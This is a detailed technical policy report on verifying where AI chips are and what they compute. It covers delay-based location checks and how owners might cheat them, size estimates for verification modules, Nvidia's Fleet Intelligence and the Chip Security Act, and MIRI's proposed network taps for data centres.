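A location check limits how far a chip can be from a landmark, a server in a known place. The landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. If the number were predictable, an owner could collect signed replies in advance and send them from a computer next door to the landmark. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

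maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. The average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds, so the round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds and the chip can be at most 933 km from the landmark. If a smuggler had taken the chip to Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit would be 4,848 km, which would not rule out China.

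The Tokyo result has very little margin. The nearest point in China, where its border meets those of Russia and North Korea, is an estimated 960 km from Osaka. An extra 0.27 milliseconds on the round trip would put that point within the distance limit. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so most of the measured delay comes from indirect routes and network equipment. A landmark in Tokyo would give a much tighter limit.

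Radio and laser signals through air or space travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fibre. Using that speed would raise the Tokyo limit to about 1,400 km. No owner could beat a test based on that speed, but it is so strict that IAPS expects chips in their declared locations to fail it often, perhaps more than half the time.

### Signing time and the fast reply path

The landmark cannot separate signing time from travel time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit. The first two times in the table come from tests of Argos, the system for proving computations on encrypted data. The third assumes that a keyed hash takes 320 clock cycles in Earl Grey's HMAC block at 118 MHz.

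| Method of reply | Time (ms) | Added distance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature by a discrete TPM | 196 | 19,600 km |
| Signature by software on the main processor | 0.136 | 14 km |
| Keyed hash in a hardware block | 0.003 | 0.3 km |

The TPM's signing time would add about 19,600 km to the distance limit, which would make the check useless because no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but then a chip that signed faster than usual would seem closer than it was. An error of 1% in the TPM's signing time would shift the limit by 196 km.

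A better solution is to do the slow signature outside the timed part:

1. The chip proves its identity with a signature and agrees a temporary secret key with the landmark. Nobody times this step.
2. The landmark starts its clock and sends a random number.
3. The chip returns a keyed hash of the number, using the temporary key.
4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the hash. It repeats the exchange several times.
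5. The chip signs a summary of the exchange and adds it to its log.

The last step is useful because the landmark also knows the temporary key and could have forged the timed replies. The chip's signature lets a third party at least confirm that the chip took part. The random number also helps date the log, since the chip must have written the entry after the landmark generated the number.

A follow-up design with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, times about 20 exchanges per landmark and keeps the shortest time. Congestion only adds delay, so the shortest time is the closest to the true travel time. The server's main processor handles the network connection because most AI chips cannot do so themselves. The processor must only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed, and must not have access to the chip's credentials.

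The temporary key also has to stay inside the module. If the main processor held it, the owner could copy it to a computer beside the landmark, which could answer almost instantly while the chip was in another country. The module itself therefore has to compute the timed reply, even if other software sends it over the network.

Almost every delay on the owner's side, whether from slow firmware, a busy main processor or a deliberate pause, makes the chip look farther away, so an owner trying to prove that it is near a landmark gains nothing by adding delay. This is why the chip does not need a trusted clock and why the follow-up design relies on timestamps from the servers. If the chip reported the times itself, an owner who could tamper with its clock could fake its distance. IAPS notes that a chip does need a reliable way to measure time if it is designed to stop working after going too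 long without passing a location check.

### Accuracy and cheating

The design can combine the limits from several landmarks to estimate where a chip is. According to the follow-up design, researchers have reached an accuracy of about 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a more precise test with 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. The test placed a server containing an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. It used no key from Nvidia and no special access to the server, so the chip needed no new circuits. But one successful run with a cooperative server is weak evidence that the test would work against an owner who is trying to cheat.

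Estimating a position gives cheats more options than checking a single limit does. An owner can shift the apparent position by adding different delays to the replies for different landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment that moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Someone who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift it by about 700 km.

Owners can also shorten delays by leasing dark fibre, a private optical line without the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can defeat a limit based on normal internet delays, but not one based on the speed of light in fibre. The follow-up design uses normal internet delays. Each landmark measures its delays to other landmarks and draws a curve that covers about 95%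 of the results. The speed-of-light limit is looser and harder to cheat, but needs more landmarks near borders.

All these checks locate the key, not the AI chip. If an owner extracts the key, any computer can use it to answer in the chip's place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name this as the main security issue. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

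If the module were a small component on the circuit board, an owner might also be able to remove it, leave it near the landmark and ship the AI chip abroad. Building the module into the AI chip would prevent this, as would the tamper-proof enclosure in the flexHEG proposal. The enclosure adds no gates to the module, but inspectors would have to check it.

Landmarks are a particular problem when rival states check each other's chips. To confirm that a chip is in a declared data centre in another country, a state needs a landmark nearby, probably inside that country, where the host government could physically tamper with it. IAPS designed its scheme mainly to catch smugglers and concludes that delay-based checks cannot reliably locate chips held by a determined state.

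### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver could locate a chip to within a few metres, but it would need an antenna, an analogue radio circuit and logic to decode the signals. A gate count leaves out the silicon that the analogue circuit would add. The signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, so the owner would have to run a cable to an outdoor antenna.

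The owner would then control everything the receiver picks up. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers built a device for about $200 that fakes them. In another experiment, a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without setting off alarms on its instruments. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals, which are harder to forge, but an owner could still try to record real signals in one place and replay them in another.

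To fake a chip's location in a timed challenge, by contrast, the owner would have to send a signal faster than light or obtain the chip's key. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* follow-up suggests authenticated satellite signals only as a supplement for data centres near borders, where a 100 km limit is too coarse.

### The circuits and code for location checks

IAPS says location checks need a unique key for each chip, secure storage for the key, a limited interface for answering challenges, and software to communicate with the landmarks. IAPS expects that the security processors already in Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips could provide all of this after a firmware update. The low estimate is therefore no new logic and three commands, or about 375 lines of code.

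The high estimate assumes a separate reply path that never has to wait for the module's other work. It has its own keyed-hash engine, signature engine, link to the outside, key register and timer, with sizes taken from similar blocks in Earl Grey:

HMAC 32.7 + OTBN 300.5 + serial interface 45.3 + key register 2.6 + timer 7.6 ≈ 389 kGE

OTBN, the signature engine, makes up 77% of the total and also needs about 92 kGE of memory. Only the untimed steps use it, so most designers would share the existing signature engine and save about 300 kGE.

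The firmware for this version might total about 2,500 lines, half for ten commands and half for drivers, temporary keys and lists of landmarks. The follow-up design uses TLS, the protocol that secures most websites, which could add far more code if the module ran it itself. The module would need a library such as mbedtls, which has about 143,000 lines in Trusted Firmware-A, although any one build would use only part of it. The main processor can run TLS instead, which is safe as long as the module authenticates its own replies.

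| Function | New logic (estimate) | New firmware lines (estimate) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, low | 3 kGE | 500 | Reuses hash circuit and protected storage |
| Logging, high | 151 kGE | 3,750 | Has its own hash circuit, flash controller and timer |
| Location, low | 0 kGE | 375 | Reuses key, hash and signature circuits |
| Location, high | 389 kGE | 2,500 | Has a separate reply path; TLS runs elsewhere |
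| Location, high, with TLS | 389 kGE | Up to 146,000 | Includes a full TLS library |

The two high estimates for logic both include a hash circuit and a timer, so adding them would count 40 kGE twice. All the estimates assume the module can already sign in whatever way the parties require. Adding quantum-resistant signatures with a block like Caliptra's Adams Bridge would take far more logic than logging and location checks combined.

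The landmarks add their own hardware and software to the system. IAPS expects that several dozen ordinary servers could check worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries, and that running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. The parties would also have to trust these servers, so the servers are part of the trusted computing base for any claim about location.

### Products and laws in late 2026

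Location checks are already in use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in monitoring service that customers installed themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and judges their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits.

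Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a program that runs on the server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. The source code of this *fleet intelligence agent* is public, with separate packages for attestation, enrolment and exporting data. No line count appears to be public, and a count of the agent's code would cover only part of the system. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide lists other software that the agent needs, including a proprietary package for managing the chips. The trusted computing base also includes the chip's firmware, which signs the attestations.

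According to the same guide, the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the agent runs without attestation. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could probably change any data the AI chip has not signed.

The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect smuggled AI chips. In mid-November 2026 it was still being considered for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking rules potentially infeasible in March. But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the rules.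 Nvidia now requires its overseas customers to use a tool that measures delays, so the industry group's objection looks weak for basic checks against smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would not specify how large a location check has to be. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, and these need no gates or code. Rehman objects that an owner could move chips before an audit announced in advance, and argues for random or short-notice inspections.

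The bill also does not require chips to enforce limits on their own location. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe an optional rule that would go further and block a chip unless it could prove it was near a trusted landmark. Such a chip would need a reliable timer, which an ordinary location check does not need. The timer would add about 8 kGE if it resembled Earl Grey's.

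## Estimated size of a complete verification module

A complete module needs a root of trust, compute accounting, a log, a location check and a way for several states to approve updates. Its size depends mainly on how it measures computation. The module could read the AI chip's existing counters, use independent meters with an open design, or re-run part of the chip's work and compare the results. The parts add up to between 2.2 million and 362 million gate equivalents (GE), or about 1 to 165 times the size of Earl Grey's logic.

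### Totals for three versions

The low gate-count totals start from Earl Grey's 2.2 million GE of logic, and the high ones from an estimated 6.3 million GE for Caliptra 2, including its second microcontroller and fuse controller. No full line count for Earl Grey's firmware appears to be public, so all the firmware totals start from Caliptra's, which has 37,000 lines for the core, or 64,100 with the code for identities and the second microcontroller. Every figure in the table is an estimate, and the gate counts exclude memories, pads and analogue parts.

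| Version | Logic (million GE) | Distinct logic (million GE) | Firmware (thousand lines) | Firmware audit (person-days) | Firmware proof (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | 2.2–6.8 | 2.2–6.8 | 40–76 | 33–62 | 28–180 |
| Independent meters | 2.3–237 | 2.2–6.8 | 40–78 | 33–63 | 28–180 |
| Partial re-run | 4.3–362 | 2.5–95 | 63–195 | 51–160 | 44–450 |

"Distinct logic" counts each repeated circuit once, so it matters more for design review, while total logic matters more for inspecting the finished chip.

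All three versions include 3 to 500 kGE for logging and location checks. The independent meters range from one 64-bit counter in each of an H100's 132 processing units to 10,000 of Petrie's licence-checking blocks at 23 kGE each. The low total for the partial re-run is based on Earl Grey's own processor making a few random checks, and includes encryption for an 800-gigabit network card. The high total adds a processor as large as one of the 148 processing units in Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell chip. The high estimate of distinct logic is probably too large, because it treats the processor as four identical quarters but doesn't account for the arithmetic circuits that would repeat within each quarter.

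The firmware figure for the partial re-run is the least certain. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declaration language and its checking system would take 20 person-years, and basic automated checks of an agreement's rules another four. At 1,000 to 5,000 finished lines of code per person-year, that comes to 24,000 to 120,000 lines, some of which might run outside the module.

The audit column applies the rate of NCC Group's Caliptra review, which took 30 person-days for code that is now 37,000 lines long. The proof column uses the 2009 rates for seL4, which are probably far too high now because of AI. Both columns leave out the hardware, because no public record shows how long a full review of a root of trust's RTL takes. The project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* may soon provide some evidence. Over 18 months, one team will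 build a control module that checks a server's firmware, anchors its identity for location audits and signs power measurements, and another team will try to break it.

### Costs of combining the functions

Some of the firmware is needed only because the functions share a module. The totals include guesses of 500 to 2,000 lines for updates that several states must approve and 1,000 to 3,000 lines for interfaces between functions.

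The approval rule is short. Petrie and Aarne's example takes 18 lines of Python, not counting comments. It hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, and accepts the update once *k* of the *n* listed parties have validly signed it. On its own, this code would accept an old version with known bugs if enough states had once signed it, so the module must also check version numbers. It also has to protect the list of signers. An update can change that list or the number of signatures needed, so one bad update could give a single state control of all later ones.

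The choice of *k*, the number of members who must sign an update, matters more than the length of the code. Petrie and colleagues suggest that modules might have to install an update every three months or else block the AI chip. If all five members of an agreement had to sign each update, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing, but if three signatures were enough, any three members could install a back door in everyone's modules.

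Each function added to a module can interact with the ones already there, so a module with five functions (secure boot, accounting, logging, location checks and updates) has ten pairs that might interact. For example, an update restarts the module, so the module has to log the restart and preserve its operation count through it. Designers can avoid some interactions by giving each function its own circuits, as the high estimates assume. Sharing circuits saves gates but creates more opportunities for mistakes like the one NCC Group found in Caliptra's shared hashing accelerator.

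Re-evaluation could take more work than the first evaluation. If five states each did quarterly audits of all the firmware in the version with existing counters, the audits would take an estimated 660 to 1,240 person-days a year at NCC Group's rate. Reviewing only the changes would take less time, but a small change can affect code elsewhere in the firmware. An AI scan of all the firmware would cost only about $320 to $610, but formal approval could still be slow. The last stage alone of one Nuvoton certification took 46 days, about half of a three-month update cycle.

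### What moves the totals most

For a module that reads existing counters, the choice of root of trust accounts for 4.1 million of the 4.6 million GE difference between the low and high totals. Most of that is Adams Bridge, Caliptra's block for quantum-resistant signatures. The small total is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the AI chip's own counters and management processors, which the parties would have to trust.

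With independent meters, the total depends on whether each circuit only counts or also enforces a licence. Counters for a whole H100 add less than 0.1 million GE, while 10,000 licence-checking blocks add 100 to 230 million GE. In the high estimate for the partial re-run, the checking processor accounts for 351 of the 362 million GE. A designer who accepted a lower chance of catching rare or brief cheating could remove almost all of that processor.

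The firmware totals assume that TLS runs on the server's main processor. Including a full TLS library in the module could add more lines of code than the entire firmware of either simpler version.

Caliptra's history suggests that the low end is too low. Its core logic roughly tripled between versions 1.0 and 2.0.3, and would still have grown by an estimated 40% without Adams Bridge. In this report's estimate, logging and location checks add at most 23% to Earl Grey, and almost nothing in the low case. A list of planned functions omits unforeseen ones. Applying 40% growth to both starting points gives 3.1 to 8.8 million GE for the version with existing counters, which is probably a safer range for planning. If the code doubled, as Caliptra's firmware memories did, the module would have 74,000 to 128,000 lines instead of 40,000 to 76,000, though doubling is probably an overestimate.

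This test provides little evidence about the other two versions, because neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan has ever added thousands of copies of a circuit, or a processor that can keep up with part of an AI chip.

### One shared module or separate devices

Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor can be much easier to audit than the AI chip it monitors, because it can be smaller and simpler, speed matters less, and its makers can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra. The totals in the table support the claim about size. Even the largest module has about 0.7% as much logic as a data-centre Blackwell chip, counting four transistors per GE.

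To deal with possible back doors, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly chosen processors with the published design. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each module and having them vote. That would roughly triple the logic, and if the designs also differed, reviewers would have to read all three. Petrie and Aarne add that one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the AI chip's work.

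Instead of a chip that both sides trust, Cankaya's working paper for MIRI proposes a design in which each side trusts only its own chips, and the two sides jointly inspect only simple analogue parts such as glass fibre. It works as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
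2. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two fused strands of glass, gives the data centre's owner a copy of the tap's output. The owner recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The output also passes through the owner's relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back. This removes any message hidden in the light's wavelength or timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the relay changed no hashes.
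4. Both sides store the hashes, and the owner keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to evaluation computers in a sealed area of the data centre.
6. At least three groups of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, re-run the work and check it against the agreement. A verdict leaves the area only if they agree.

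The tap can therefore be a chip that only the verifier trusts. A trojan in it could still read the owner's data but would have no easy way to send the data out unnoticed. The evaluation computers can even use untrusted AI chips. A small trusted controller gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the owner's claimed result, so the chip cannot simply copy it.

### How small a tap is

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions tap prototypes by Ulyssean (2025) and Amodo (2026), but no gate or line count for either appears to be public. The best available figure is Cankaya's estimate, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, that a tap on a 400-gigabit link would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. That FPGA has 522,720 lookup tables, the small configurable elements it uses in place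 of gates, so the tap would need at most about 131,000. If each lookup table replaces 5 to 15 GE, the tap would need at most 0.7 to 2.0 million GE (estimate).

A fast tap could therefore have almost as much logic as Earl Grey, but most of it would be copies. A SHA-3 hash circuit that performs one of the 24 rounds per clock cycle handles:

1,088 bits ÷ 24 cycles × 300 million cycles per second = 13.6 gigabits per second

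A 400-gigabit link would need an estimated 30 such circuits. A reviewer would have to understand only one of them, plus the circuit that reads packet headers and the connections between the circuits. The tap would need no firmware.

The closest measured prototype is TrustGuard, which Cankaya's working paper cites, though it is a different kind of device. Its small "sentry" chip repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results match. An FPGA version of the sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, about 15% of the count for Earl Grey's top level.

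A tap that only hashed would let the owner smuggle data out, for example through packet timing or header fields that can hold arbitrary values. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a device that overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values have to be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. To prevent this, each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the two numbers together determine each random value.

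The device also needs about 200 bytes of memory per connection. For 200,000 connections, which is more than Cankaya and colleagues expect on a data centre's outside links, it would need 40 MB, about 300 times Earl Grey's main memory. So far, they have built only a Python simulation, which handles about 39 megabits per second. Researchers at Rice University built a high-speed device of this kind from a programmable network switch, but according to Cankaya's working paper, nobody has yet built one in fixed FPGA logic.

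A simpler device could measure only how much data passes and how fast. MIRI reports experiments in which limits on bandwidth distinguished training from ordinary use of a finished model. Such a device would need no hash circuits, but it would reveal much less about what the chips were doing.

### What moves out of the module

The tap needs no operation counters, location check, long-term log or rules about permitted AI work. It also avoids most of the re-evaluation problem, because a new rule changes only the software on the evaluation computers. The verifier can run the updated software on old records, so a cheater would have to guess what future versions might detect.

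The owner has to store much more data than a log with one 128-byte record per chip per minute. Cankaya's research note estimates that a site with 200,000 AI chips exchanges about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world. Keeping all of that traffic would take an estimated 6.5 petabytes a day, about 176,000 times as much as the log. Most of the traffic is repetitive formatting around each word of a model's output, so it should compress well.

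Cankaya estimates that even with 100 times that traffic, the tap hardware would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of a $9.3 billion data centre. The data to be stored would then grow to about 650 petabytes a day before compression, unless the owner could regenerate some of it on demand.

Physical guarding is likely to cost much more than the taps. Nothing may leave the servers except through a tapped link, so the verifier has to watch for hidden radios, signals on power lines and extra cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that materials for these defenses would cost less than 1% of the cost of the monitored cluster. For a $9.3 billion site, that would be up to $93 million, or up to about 100 times the price of the taps, excluding guards' wages.

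The evaluation computers are far larger than any module in the table, but a site needs only a few of them. Cankaya's working paper suggests that three server racks might be enough. If every AI chip at the site instead had a guarantee processor as fast as one of Blackwell's 148 processing units, those processors together would have the capacity of about 1,350 Blackwell chips (estimate). Pooling the work saves a lot of silicon because the verifier needs only a random sample from the whole site. But the evaluation computers handle model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter.

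### The best replies

FlexHEG's defenders can reply that a tap only works in a guarded building, while a module sealed in with the AI chip could travel with it to a customer abroad. The module could also monitor work that stays inside the data centre, and block forbidden work instead of only providing evidence afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues concede that their taps make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, but do not directly prevent the work.

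The taps also do not yet prevent all leaks. If evaluators cannot reproduce a model's output exactly, they have to tolerate small differences, and an owner could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (a word or part of one). At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this could leak up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

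MIRI's strongest reply is that shrinking a shared chip does not solve the trust problem. Scans of sample chips would probably miss a trojan made only by changing dopants. The sealed enclosure is also weak, because Petrie and Aarne themselves think state attackers could probably defeat the best current ones. Timing also favours the taps. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months using existing components. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG would take two to four years if it is easy to add to existing hardware. If it has to be part of the AI chip, they expect the new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

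The argument for the MIRI design is stronger for large data centres in rival states, because guarding a few buildings looks more achievable than proving that a shared chip has no trojan. A module makes more sense where chips are scattered among many owners, or where the parties already trust the manufacturer and mainly want to catch smugglers and dishonest customers. The version that reads existing counters may be enough there.
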